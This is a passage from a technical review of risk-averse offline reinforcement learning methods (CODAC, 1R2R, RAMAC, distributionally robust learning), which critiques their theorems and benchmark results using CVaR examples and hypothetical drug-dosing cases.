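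Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the dual form of CVaR: training for the least favourable reweighting may protect a policy in states that differ from those in the data. Longer episodes also helped, because a robot that leans less falls later and collects more reward. Noise in the estimates seems to matter too, since on both cheetah datasets, training for CVaR at level 0.25 gave a better CVaR at level 0.1 than training for level 0.1 directly.

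Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the policy in the simulator at regular intervals during training and kept the version with the best CVaR, a selection method that a hospital could not use.

### CODAC: lowering every quantile

Imitation works badly when the data come from a poor policy. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead applied CQL's penalty to the quantiles. Their method, CODAC, minimises

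λ E[ log Σₐ exp z_τ(s, a) − z_τ(s, a_rec) ] + quantile loss

where a_rec is the recorded action and the average runs over recorded states and over levels τ.

The main theorem concerns a simpler version, which evaluates one fixed policy and has a separate entry for every state, action and level. A fixed number c₀(s, a) sets how strongly the penalty applies to each action. If the squared difference between quantiles measures the fit, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

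z_τ(s, a) = target quantile − c(s, a), with c(s, a) = λ c₀(s, a)/2

Ma and colleagues choose c₀ = π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1, the same ratio as in CQL, and add a constant where necessary to keep it positive. They prove that if λ is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated quantile at every level is at or below the true one, for every action in every recorded state. Any weighted average of the estimated quantiles, including the average return and CVaR, is then also a lower bound, whereas CQL's corresponding theorem covers only the average return.

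The proof has three steps:

1. Sampling error: the records give the share of returns below any value to within ε = √(5S ln(4SA/δ)/n), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and n is the number of records of that state and action. If the density of returns is at least ζ everywhere, this moves a quantile by at most Δ = ε/ζ.
2. One update: an exact Bellman update would leave the true distribution unchanged. The estimated update can raise a quantile by at most Δ, and the penalty then lowers it by c. If c is at least Δ for every state and action, the result is at or below the truth.
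3. Repetition: lower quantiles in the next state can only give lower quantiles now. Further updates therefore keep the estimates at or below the truth, and they converge to the algorithm's final answer.

The estimates can be far too low, because the penalties add up over the horizon. The published theorem bounds the shortfall by the largest value of (c − Δ)/(1−γ). The minus sign looks like an error, since sampling error can also lower a quantile and the argument supports c + Δ.

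### Where the theorem's premises fail

The proof requires every action to appear in every recorded state. Ma and colleagues suggest giving missing actions a tiny artificial probability. This avoids a division by zero in c₀, but the theorem still does not hold, because missing actions have n = 0, which makes the sampling error Δ infinite, and no λ is large enough.

A more unusual assumption is that returns have a smooth distribution whose density never falls below ζ between the smallest and largest possible return. A return of 1 for survival and 0 for death violates this, because no returns fall between the two. Suppose 25% of patients die after a given dose, but only 24% of those who received it in the dataset died. The true quantile at level 0.245 is 0, and the estimated one is 1. More data narrows the range of levels at which this happens, but the error at those levels is still 1.

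CVaR is much less sensitive. At level 0.5, its true value is 0.50 and its estimate from the data is 0.52. The difficulty therefore comes from bounding each quantile separately, not from CVaR itself. The premise also excludes returns that combine survival with a smaller penalty, such as one for days on a ventilator, if the penalty for death is so large that no survivor's return comes close to the return for death.

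Even when the premises hold, the guarantee can require a very large penalty. Suppose there are 100 states, five actions, returns between 0 and 1, and 10,000 records of each action in each state. The density cannot be above 1 everywhere on that range, so ζ is at most 1, and with δ = 0.05 the sampling error Δ is at least 0.73. The penalty would have to lower each quantile by most of the range of returns at every update.

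In the theorem, the penalty also lowers all quantiles of an action by the same amount, so the distribution shifts down but keeps its shape. A drug with only two recorded results, both good, gets a lower score but still appears to have no risk of disaster. Its CVaR and its average fall equally, although the worst tenth of outcomes is usually harder to estimate than the average from the same number of records. Rigter and colleagues' method, 1R2R, instead uses a single risk measure for both ignorance and chance.

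The neural-network version lacks the guarantee, but it still underestimated returns in Ma and colleagues' walker tests. On the replay data, CODAC predicted an average return of 98 and achieved 127, while O-RAAC predicted 770,000 and achieved 118. Removing the penalty also lowered CODAC's scores on three medium-expert datasets from 94–112 to 6–26.

### Safe routes and a walking robot

In the navigation tests, a robot must reach a goal quickly, and a circular danger zone lies between many of its starting points and the goal. Each step inside the zone brings a large penalty with a small probability. The data came from a risk-neutral learner that often crossed the zone. The table shows results for a simple point-shaped robot, for which the penalty is 50 and its probability is 0.1. Violations are the number of steps inside the zone over 100 test episodes.

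| Method | Average return | Median return | CVaR at level 0.1 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, maximising CVaR | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.73 | 0 |
| CODAC, maximising the average | −8.60 | −4.05 | −51.96 | 108 |
| O-RAAC | −10.67 | −4.55 | −64.12 | 139 |
| CQL | −7.51 | −4.18 | −43.44 | 93 |

The CVaR version never entered the zone, although no policy in the data avoided it completely. CODAC had combined parts of recorded routes into a safer one. O-RAAC's imitator makes such combinations difficult.

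But the safe route was also better on average. Each step in the zone lowers the return by 5 on average, and the risk-neutral version took about one such step per episode, while its median return was less than 1 higher than that of the version trained for CVaR. A learner that estimated average returns correctly should also have avoided the zone. The test therefore shows that training for CVaR led to a good policy, but not that risk aversion was necessary. The penalties also leave gaps in the distribution of returns, so the theorem's assumptions don't hold for this task.

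With a four-legged robot, the CVaR version had fewer violations than the risk-neutral version (348 versus 936), but a slightly lower average return (−456 versus −433).

The advantage largely disappeared on the D4RL robots with random penalties. On the walker's medium data, the CVaR version had a worse tail than methods that ignore risk:

| Method | CVaR at level 0.1 | Standard deviation across runs | Average return |
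|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, maximising CVaR | 902 | 492 | 1,121 |
| CODAC, maximising the average | 1,159 | 357 | 1,537 |
| CQL | 1,344 | 248 | 1,524 |

CODAC's CVaR version had the better CVaR on five of the nine datasets, and its risk-neutral version did on the other four. Ma and colleagues suggest that the average and CVaR are strongly correlated on these tasks, so a policy with a good average usually has a good tail too. They also suspect that CVaR estimates are noisier and make training unstable. The measurements are noisy too, because each of the five runs had only ten test episodes, so CVaR at level 0.1 was the return of that run's worst episode.

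Ma and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by testing policies in the simulator, which they list as a limitation. The lower bound depends on the penalty's strength, so a user with only a fixed dataset would not know whether the bound holds.

### An objective that is neither static nor dynamic

O-RAAC and CODAC both choose, in each state, the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that this rule does not, in general, optimise either static or dynamic CVaR. To illustrate their two counterexamples with numbers, let α be 0.4.

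Suppose a fair coin toss pays 1 or 0. The episode ends after a 1, but after a 0 the learner chooses between a sure 0.1 and a second fair toss that pays 1 or 0. The worst 40% of outcomes of the second toss are all 0, so the rule selects the sure 0.1. The total is then 0.1 or 1 with equal probability, and its static CVaR is 0.1. Always tossing again gives a total of 0 with probability one quarter and 1 otherwise, so its static CVaR is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 1)/0.4 = 0.375. This better policy needs no memory of past rewards, because the choice arises only after a 0. The rule fails because it evaluates the second toss in isolation, using the one-half probability that this toss pays 0 instead of the one-quarter probability that both tosses do.

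Now suppose the learner must choose at the start between a certain payoff of 0.1 and a gamble that pays 1 unless two fair coin tosses both fail. The critic estimates the whole distribution of the gamble's return and correctly gives it a CVaR of 0.375, so the rule chooses the gamble. Dynamic CVaR applies the measure at each toss separately and values the gamble at 0, so the dynamic optimum is the certain 0.1. The rule therefore misses the dynamic optimum here, having missed the static optimum in the previous problem.

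This undermines O-RAAC's justification for policies that depend only on the current state. Armengol Urpí and colleagues cite a theorem by Ruszczyński that such policies are sufficient, but the theorem is about dynamic risk, whereas their critic estimates the CVaR of the total remaining return. CODAC's lower bound still holds because it concerns the evaluation of a fixed policy, but CODAC has no guarantee that choosing actions by its estimates leads to the policy with the best CVaR.

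The rule tends to be too cautious when an episode contains many small independent risks, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Lim and Malik tested this on a chain of three decisions. One action gives an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other gives an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over the whole chain, always taking the riskier action is the best fixed choice for every α above about 0.63, but at the last decision the rule takes the cautious action for any α below about 0.83. The D4RL robot tasks also spread many small random penalties over hundreds of steps, so O-RAAC and CODAC may be overcautious there.

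### Repairs that remember past rewards

Lim and Malik fix the rule with a running threshold, which works like the budget described earlier. At the start of an episode, the program picks the action with the best CVaR and sets the threshold b to the α-quantile of that action's return. After each reward r, it replaces b with (b − r)/γ. From then on, it chooses the action whose return distribution has the smallest average shortfall below b.

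In the coin example, the threshold b starts at 1 and is still 1 after a reward of 0. The sure 0.1 falls short of b by 0.9 and the second toss by 0.5 on average, so the learner now tosses again. The critic does not need b as an extra input, because its predicted distribution gives the shortfall for any b.

The critic stores one distribution for each state and action, but the best later decisions may depend on the threshold. Lim and Malik therefore prove only that, under further conditions, the correct distribution is a stable solution of their method if the best policy needs no memory. They do not establish whether training converges to it. In their experiments on stock options, the method had a better CVaR than the original rule, especially at low α. It also did better on the Atari game Asterix, where the original rule was worse than a risk-neutral learner even on the measure it was meant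 to optimize.

Later work has tried to close the gap. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises Lim and Malik's method for lacking a convergence proof, handling only CVaR, and using a learned distribution to set the threshold. It proposes TQL, an algorithm with a convergence result that works with other risk measures. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) describes another approach, which includes a "stock" of past rewards in the state.

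Tracking past rewards exactly makes learning harder, because in the standard budget method every reward is zero until the last step. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) finds the same problem in a recent distributional method and proposes redistributing the reward. It also describes work by Kim and Min that avoids a budget by learning two functions, one for the value of the tail and one for its probability. It adds that most methods for static CVaR still search only among policies that ignore the past.

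### Policies that can represent several good actions

A policy that outputs a single bell-shaped distribution over doses favours half a dose when some doctors give no dose and others give a full one, as TD3+BC's penalty does. Diffusion models avoid this because they can learn distributions with several separate peaks. They generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps.

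*Diffusion Policies for Risk-Averse Behavior Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced UDAC, an uncertainty-aware method with a diffusion policy. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, treat UDAC as O-RAAC with a diffusion model as the imitator. They argue that a better imitator does not solve O-RAAC's main problem, which is that the adjuster can push an action outside the data. For example, if the recorded doses lie within a narrow band and the adjuster can change a dose by more than its distance to the edge of the band, some adjusted doses will probably fall outside the band.

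RAMAC has no separate adjuster. It trains the generative policy itself to maximise

E[CVaR_α(Z(s, a))] + λ E[log π(a_rec|s)]

The CVaR term uses actions the policy generates, and the λ term rewards the policy for giving recorded actions a high probability. The main version uses a diffusion model and replaces the λ term with that model's usual training loss.

Fukazawa and colleagues prove that imitation limits how often a policy takes unfamiliar actions. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the behaviour policy, averaged over the behaviour policy's actions. The probability that the policy takes an action the behaviour policy never takes is at most 1 − exp(−D). They also show that if this probability is δ, CVaR falls by at most δ/α times the range of possible returns.

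Both limits are weaker than they look. With D = 0.1, the policy could take unfamiliar actions 9.5% of the time, and at α = 0.1 the possible loss of CVaR is 95% of the range. To limit the loss to 1% of the range at that α, D would have to be about 0.001. An action also counts as familiar if the behaviour policy has any chance of taking it, so the bound doesn't protect against actions that are merely rare. Fukazawa and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for finite datasets.

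Fukazawa and colleagues tested RAMAC on six D4RL datasets with random penalties. Its diffusion version had the best CVaR on five of them. On the walker's medium-expert data, for example, it scored 573, compared with 468 for the best risk-neutral method and 359 for O-RAAC. On the sixth, the hopper's medium-expert data, it scored −167 and O-RAAC scored 375. Yet RAMAC took fewer unfamiliar actions there (0.8%, compared with O-RAAC's 2.7%), so staying close to the data was evidently not enough for a good CVaR. They think O-RAAC copes better with this task's sharp boundary between safe and dangerous postures.

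The scores of older methods vary widely between papers. On the hopper's replay data, Ma and colleagues reported a CVaR of 1,450 for CODAC and 525 for O-RAAC. On the corresponding dataset with similar penalties, Fukazawa and colleagues reported −160 and −129, respectively. Much of this variation must come from differences in the datasets, settings or code, and their effect is larger than most of the differences between methods.

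### Planning with a risk level chosen afterwards

*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) uses diffusion to generate plans instead of single actions. The model generates the next 32 states from the current one, and a second network predicts the action that would lead to the first of them. A distributional critic predicts the returns of each plan. As the diffusion model removes noise from a plan, the program repeatedly adjusts the plan slightly to raise its predicted CVaR. Because the critic provides every quantile, a user can change the risk level without retraining, whereas O-RAAC, CODAC and RAMAC need a new policy for each level.

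The critic learns from the returns that followed each recorded sequence, not from its own estimates. This prevents errors from spreading backwards through the Bellman equation. But those returns depend on what the behaviour policy did after the 32 steps, so they can be too low for a better policy or too high for a worse one. RS-Diffuser scores each plan by the CVaR of the remaining return, without tracking past rewards, so Lim and Malik's objection also applies to it.

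Gong reports higher returns, better worst cases and fewer violations than earlier methods on the D4RL robots with random penalties and on the navigation tasks. In the D4RL tests, chance affects only the rewards and the robots move deterministically, which suits a method that plans a sequence of states. In medicine, chance also affects the states, so a plan can depend on good luck. A plan in which the patient's heartbeat stays regular would have a good predicted CVaR even if the drug often makes it irregular.

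## Treating ignorance and chance as one risk

O-RAAC and CODAC handle ignorance and chance with separate techniques. Rigter and colleagues, who developed the 1R2R algorithm, argue that a single risk measure can handle both, because a bad outcome is bad whether it comes from scarce data or bad luck. A learner that avoids actions whose predicted outcomes vary widely will avoid both dangers, provided its predictions vary more where data are scarce.

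### From an ensemble to a cautious policy

1R2R first trains seven neural networks on the dataset and keeps the five that best predict 1,000 held-out steps. For a given state and action, each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, and 1R2R mixes the five distributions with equal weight. The mixture can be wide because the individual distributions are wide, which represents chance, or because their means differ, which represents ignorance.

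The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It starts from a recorded state and lets the current policy choose an action.
2. It draws ten candidate next states from the mixture.
3. It estimates the value of each candidate and reweights the ten using the dual form of CVaR. At α = 0.5, the five worst candidates get a probability of 1/5 each and the five best get none.
4. It draws one next state with these new probabilities and adds the step to a synthetic dataset. Depending on the task, it simulates one step or five in a row.
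5. It updates the values and the policy with a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, using half real and half synthetic data.

The synthetic data are already biased towards bad outcomes, so an algorithm that only computes averages can learn risk-averse values without a distributional critic. The objective is dynamic CVaR because the reweighting happens at every step. 1R2R optimises it only approximately, since it does not reweight the real data.

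Rigter and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step problem in which the action is a number. A learner that maximises the average outcome picks 1, which lies outside the data. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 has the best average outcome, but its outcomes vary widely. With CVaR at level 0.1, the learner picks −0.35, which is well covered by the data and has predictable outcomes.

### How noise hides ignorance

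The supporting theory covers a single step. Let σ_A be the standard deviation that each network predicts, and σ_E the standard deviation of the networks' centres around their average. If all these distributions are normal, the two variances add. If the value of the next state also changes linearly, with slope K, then

CVaR_α = V − c_α |K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where V is the value at the average centre. The factor c_α is the height of the standard normal curve at its α-quantile, divided by α. At α = 0.1 it is about 1.75.

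In the formula, either kind of uncertainty lowers the score, but the square root makes the effect of each depend on the other. With a slope of 1, σ_A = 4 for chance and σ_E = 3 for ignorance, the penalty is 1.75 × 5, or about 8.8. Chance alone would give a penalty of 7.0, so ignorance adds only 1.8. If outcomes did not vary by chance, the same ignorance would give a penalty of 5.3. With σ_A = 12, it would add about 0.6.

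This weakens the protection against thin data. Suppose the true centre is drawn from the distribution of centres. Without chance variation, the score at α = 0.1 lies below the action's true value with probability 96%. With chance variation, it lies below the action's true CVaR with probability 72% when σ_A = 4 and 59% when σ_A = 12. A lower confidence bound would keep this probability fixed as σ_A changes.

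More records do not remove the problem. An average over n records has an error of about σ_A/√n, which for 100 records is a tenth of σ_A. Including that error under the square root raises the penalty by only half a percent. The merged penalty is least sensitive to ignorance in noisy regions, where a learner needs the most data to estimate the average.

Rigter and colleagues trained 1R2R with α at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, for which c_α is about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. These penalties are mild for one step but accumulate over an episode. The reported scores use a different measure, static CVaR at level 0.1. They chose α and the number of simulated steps for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, and they also tuned the competing methods.

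### Currency, HIV and falling robots

One of those competitors helps to separate the two kinds of caution. In *RAMBO-RL* (2022), the same three researchers had trained a policy to raise its return in an adversarial model, which was itself trained to lower that return. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the adversarial model must stay close, on average over the recorded states and actions, to the model that best fits the data, so it can predict very bad outcomes mainly where there are no records. Because RAMBO maximises the average return under the worst plausible model, it is pessimistic about ignorance but neutral about chance.

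In the currency task, a trader must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and fluctuates, but tends to rise towards 1.5. Waiting is better on average but risks a fall in the rate. The HIV task simulates 1,000 days of treatment with two drugs whose effectiveness varies randomly, and the reward penalises side effects. Scores use D4RL's scale, on which 100 is an expert's average.

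| Method | Currency: CVaR at 0.1 | Currency: average | HIV: CVaR at 0.1 | HIV: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| TD3+BC | 27.0 | 100.4 | 35.8 | 70.5 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

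The results on the currency task show that 1R2R is averse to chance. Its average return is 21 points lower than that of its risk-neutral version, and its CVaR is 33 points higher. The results are weak evidence about how it handles ignorance, because one network does almost as well as five, and a single network gives no disagreement from which to estimate ignorance. CODAC, which handles the two uncertainties separately, has a slightly better CVaR than 1R2R.

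On the HIV task, 1R2R scores about twice as high as CODAC. Rigter and colleagues suggest that CODAC does worse because its distributional critic is hard to train on such noisy data. But RAMBO, which is risk-neutral, scores nearly as high as 1R2R on both measures. Pessimism about the model was apparently enough to do well in the worst tenth of episodes, so the result does not show that aversion to chance helped.

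D4RL's original robot tasks test the other half of the claim more cleanly, because the robots move deterministically and any variation in the predictions reflects errors in the networks. When Rigter and colleagues removed the risk-averse reweighting, training diverged in at least one of five runs on several datasets, including the random data for both the hopper and the walker. On the hopper's replay data, the average score fell from 92.9 to 55.3. Training also diverged on the two random datasets when they kept the reweighting but used a single network.

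These ablations show that the learner needs some caution about ignorance, as the theory of pessimism already implies. They do not show that one merged penalty is better than two separate ones. Testing that would require a version with the same five networks and a separate weight for each kind of uncertainty, which Rigter and colleagues leave to future work.

In the experiments, random pushes, like gusts of wind, made the robots' movements uncertain. The table gives CVaR at level 0.1 for the stronger pushes.

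| Dataset | 1R2R | CODAC | RAMBO | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 38.6 | 36.8 | 36.5 | 38.7 | 37.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 51.4 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 35.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 35.5 | 47.1 | 38.5 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| Walker, medium | 19.4 | 32.2 | 19.7 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 46.0 | 43.1 | 42.2 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 10.8 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

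1R2R does best on the varied replay data. On the walker's medium-expert data it scores only 10.8, while TD3+BC, which ignores risk and stays near the recorded actions, scores 60.2. Rigter and colleagues cite earlier findings that model-based methods do worse on data that mix distinct policies, and RAMBO's score of 1.9 fits this. Ignorance hidden by noise may also contribute to 1R2R's low score, but it cannot fully explain it, because 1R2R copes well with equally strong pushes on the replay data.

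A bigger ensemble did not give a better estimate of ignorance. With 15 networks instead of five, the walker's medium-expert score was 11.5, and its medium score fell from 19.4 to 4.1. Training on synthetic data alone reduced the replay score from 46.0 to 1.8. Rigter and colleagues think the real records help correct the model's errors. The claim that risk aversion alone keeps the policy near the data is therefore too strong for these noisy tasks, where half of every training batch consists of real, unweighted records.

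### When the environment changes

1R2R and RAMBO both assume that the policy will run in the environment that produced the data. This assumption can fail if a policy learned in one hospital is used in another with older patients, or if a virus becomes resistant to a drug. More records from the first hospital would not reveal either change.

Distributionally robust learning prepares for such changes by planning for a whole set of environments. It starts from the nominal transition probabilities, which are those of the environment that produced the data, and allows an imagined adversary to alter them within limits. A common limit is a maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence η from the nominal probabilities, separately for each state and action. The Bellman equation becomes

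Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over P of E_P[max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′)]

where P ranges over the allowed probabilities for the next state. This is dynamic risk in its dual form. With a divergence limit of η, the risk measure is EVaR at level exp(−η).

*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) proved an early version of this equivalence, including a case for exponential utility in which the adversary is penalized for changing the probabilities instead of being held to a fixed limit. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) extended the penalized version to every convex risk measure. For entropic risk, the penalty at each step is the divergence penalty from the dual form.

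In the earlier dosing example, the high dose leads to a state worth 0.9 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0.4 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.75 without discounting. A planner who trusts these probabilities and uses entropic risk with β = 4 scores the dose at 0.63. A second planner cares only about the average but fears that the probabilities are wrong. The adversary's best move is to lower the chance of the good state to 0.24, which reduces the average to 0.52. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.11 for changing the probabilities gives 0.63 again. Both planners would make the same choices, so we couldn't tell from those choices which one fears bad luck and which fears a wrong model.

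Static CVaR has a similar interpretation. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved that it equals the worst average return when the adversary has one budget, a factor of 1/α, for the whole episode instead of a new one at every step. They therefore proposed CVaR as a single way to handle both variable outcomes and modelling errors. Hau and colleagues' counterexample affects Chow and colleagues' method for finding the best policy, but not this interpretation of a given policy's CVaR.

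Despite this equivalence, CVaR and entropic risk only reweight outcomes to which the model already assigns some probability, so they cannot account for a disaster that is missing from a small sample of offline data. 1R2R can partly avoid this problem because its networks may make different predictions where data is scarce.

Zhang and colleagues' offline algorithm uses the equivalence without adding pessimism about the data. It learns the average of exp(−β max Q(s′, a′)) by ordinary regression, then takes the logarithm. This is convenient because a record with one next state gives an unbiased estimate of the average but not of its logarithm. But their guarantee requires data that cover the states and actions any policy could reach under a range of altered environments. They leave open whether pessimism could relax this requirement.

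### Two worst cases, one inside the other

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two fears apart. Their method first finds all models that fit the data about as well as the best-fitting one. Around each of these models it then draws a second set, containing the changed environments that the policy should survive. A policy's score is

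min over plausible models P of { min over changed versions P′ of P of the policy's average return in P′ }

and the method picks the policy with the highest score.

Suppose 80 of 100 patients recovered on a treatment, and the hospital wants to allow for a drop of 0.05 in the recovery rate after a change of environment. A 95% confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality extends 0.14 below the observed rate, so the score is 0.80 − 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.61. With 8,000 recoveries among 10,000 patients, the score is 0.80 − 0.014 − 0.05, or about 0.74. The allowance for limited data shrinks as records accumulate, while the allowance for change stays the same. This score subtracts both allowances in full, whereas in 1R2R's formula a small allowance has little effect when the other is large.

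Blanchet and colleagues prove, for several classes of model, that the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded episodes. The data need to cover only the best robust policy, but in every environment in the second set. If older patients more often develop a racing heart, the first hospital's records must include enough patients with a racing heart, even if such patients are rare there.

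For problems with a finite number of states, Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, had already combined a robust Bellman update with a penalty for thin data. The robust part is easy to compute, because the worst average within divergence η is also

max over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log E[exp(−βV(s′))] − η/β }

which is entropic risk at the most favourable β, minus a charge. Their algorithm then subtracts a penalty proportional to

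(H/η) / √(N(s, a) p_min(s, a))

where N(s, a) is the number of records of that state and action, and p_min is the smallest nonzero estimated probability of any next state. An ordinary penalty needs no such term. The robust one does because the adversary can shift weight to the rarest outcome, and the product N × p_min is the number of times that outcome occurs in the data. If a complication follows a dose once in 1,000 times, 10,000 records contain only about ten examples of it.

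For small ε, the table gives the number of records needed to come within ε of the best robust value, leaving out constants and logarithms. C is a version of the concentrability coefficient that covers every environment in the set, and p is the smallest nonzero transition probability under the best robust policy.

| Result | Records | Divergence limit η |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for Shi and Chi's algorithm | SC/(p(1−γ)⁴η²ε²) | Any η above 0 |
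| Necessary for any algorithm | SC/((1−γ)³ε²) | At most about 1−γ |
| Necessary for any algorithm | SC/(p(1−γ)²η²ε²) | About log(1/p) |

With 1,000 states, C = 5, γ = 0.95, p = 0.01 and η = log(100) ≈ 4.6, the algorithm needs roughly 4 billion records to come within 1 of the best value. The lower bound is about 9 million records. The two differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 400 here.

Shi and Chi call the algorithm near-optimal except in its dependence on the horizon, but the matching lower bound holds only for η near log(1/p), an extreme setting in which the adversary can make an outcome of probability p certain. The gap between the upper and lower bounds widens when η is small. The upper bound grows without limit as η approaches zero, even though the robust problem then becomes the ordinary one, for which about 40 million records were enough in the earlier example with the same numbers.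 The dependence on p is also a problem for large state spaces, where many next states are extremely unlikely.

These bounds depend strongly on how the adversary's limit is defined. Blanchet and colleagues' bound for large state spaces contains a factor exponential in the horizon when the limit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but not when it is total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability). *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) also uses total variation and, for linear models with d features, reduces the data requirement of earlier work by a factor of at least d. 1R2R has no guarantee of this kind, and Bahrami and colleagues note that 1R2R also has none for the entropic problem they study.

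### One setting or two

For a single decision about a single patient, merging ignorance and chance is hard to fault if the learner's beliefs are sound. The mixture of plausible models then gives the patient's chances as well as anyone can know them, and the patient has no reason to care which part of the risk comes from ignorance. Merging also avoids having to label each piece of uncertainty as ignorance or chance, which the usual measures do poorly, and it leaves the user only one level of caution to choose.

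Ignorance and chance are better kept separate when decisions repeat, because they accumulate differently. Suppose a patient receives 25 doses whose effects add up, with standard deviations of 4 from chance and 3 from ignorance for each dose, as before. Chance varies independently between doses and partly cancels, so its standard deviation over the whole course is 4 × √25 = 20. A mistaken belief about the drug repeats with every dose, so ignorance contributes 3 × 25 = 75. Ignorance is therefore by far the larger risk over the course, even though chance is larger for a single dose.

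1R2R's mixture treats the models' errors as if they were new at every step. Dynamic CVaR compensates by applying the full penalty at each step, but it also fully penalizes chance variation that would have cancelled out across steps. At α = 0.1, its penalties total 219, whereas static CVaR would subtract 136 with the error held fixed over the course. Rigter and colleagues chose dynamic risk despite its excess caution because it discourages the policy from leaving the data at any step, and because simulating whole episodes would let the model's errors build up.

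Users may also want different amounts of caution about ignorance and chance. A hospital that aims for the highest average survival should be neutral about chance but still pessimistic where it has little data. RAMBO offers that combination, and it earned 99.6 on average on the currency task. In 1R2R, reducing the aversion to chance also reduces the protection against ignorance.

Rigter and colleagues suggest composite risk measures as a next step, with a separate setting for each source of risk. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming For On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) develops such a framework, though for on-policy learning, in which the learner gathers data with its own policy. An inner risk measure scores the random outcomes under each possible model, and an outer one scores the uncertainty about which model is right.

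If both risk measures are CVaR at level 0.1, the penalty in the one-step example is 7.0 + 5.3 = 12.3 instead of 8.8, and ignorance adds 5.3 however noisy the outcomes are. A user who finds this too cautious can relax either level without changing the other. But the learner must estimate ignorance and chance separately.

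## How much data risk-averse learning needs

Suppose a hospital has records of three drugs for the same condition and scores each patient's outcome from −10 to 10.

| Drug | Patients | Recorded outcomes | Average | CVaR at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 6 for everyone | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4,000 | 10 for 90%, −10 for 10% | 8 | −10 |
| C | 2 | 10 for both | 10 | 10 |

Drug C has the best recorded average and the best recorded CVaR. Risk aversion alone does not stop the hospital from choosing it, because its two recorded results are both good and show no sign of a bad tail. The hospital also needs a penalty for small samples, and the right size of that penalty depends on what the hospital is estimating.

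For the average, it can use Hoeffding's inequality. If the three bounds together may fail with probability at most 0.05, the lower confidence bound for a drug with n patients is

observed average − 20 √( ln(3/0.05) / (2n) )

where 20 is the range of outcomes. With 4,000 patients the penalty is about 0.45, so A scores 5.5 and B scores 7.5. With two patients it is about 20, which puts C below the worst possible outcome. The hospital picks B.

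For CVaR, it can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of a whole distribution. For every threshold t at once, the recorded share of outcomes at or below t is close to the true share. If those shares are off by at most 0.01, CVaR at level α is off by at most 0.01 × 20/α. The lower confidence bound is therefore

observed CVaR − (20/α) √( ln(6/0.05) / (2n) )

At α = 0.1 and n = 4,000, the penalty is about 4.9. Drug A scores 1.1 and the other two drugs score below −10, so the hospital picks A.

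The CVaR penalty is about eleven times the other one. The inequality allows for 2.4% of A's future patients doing very badly, although none of the 4,000 did. Those patients would make up about a quarter of the worst tenth, so dividing by α makes them count ten times as much. The rest of the difference comes from the logarithm, which is larger because this version of the inequality covers errors in both directions. To reduce the CVaR penalty to 0.45, the hospital would need about 117 times as many patients, or 468,000.

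This is far too cautious for drug A. If more than about 0.1% of patients did worse than 6, the probability of seeing no such case among 4,000 patients would be below 1/60. Even if 0.1% of patients scored −10, A's CVaR would be about 5.8.

The inequality is also loose in general. Only a fraction α of patients fall below the threshold in the CVaR formula, so for large samples the standard error of the estimate stays below about 20/√(αn), which is 1 here. Based on the standard error, the number of patients needed grows like 1/α as α shrinks, rather than the 1/α² implied by the inequality.

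### One decision per patient

Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, extend this reasoning from three drugs to policies that choose a treatment from the patient's condition. Each patient still receives only one decision. Their method does the following for every candidate policy π:

1. It estimates the distribution of outcomes under π from the patients who happened to get the treatment π would have chosen. If doctors gave that treatment to one in four such patients, each of them counts four times.
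2. It computes the chosen risk measure from this estimated distribution.
3. It subtracts L × R(π), where R(π) limits the error in the distribution and L is the most that the risk score can change per unit of that error.

It then picks the policy with the highest result. For n patients and A treatments, one version of the error limit is

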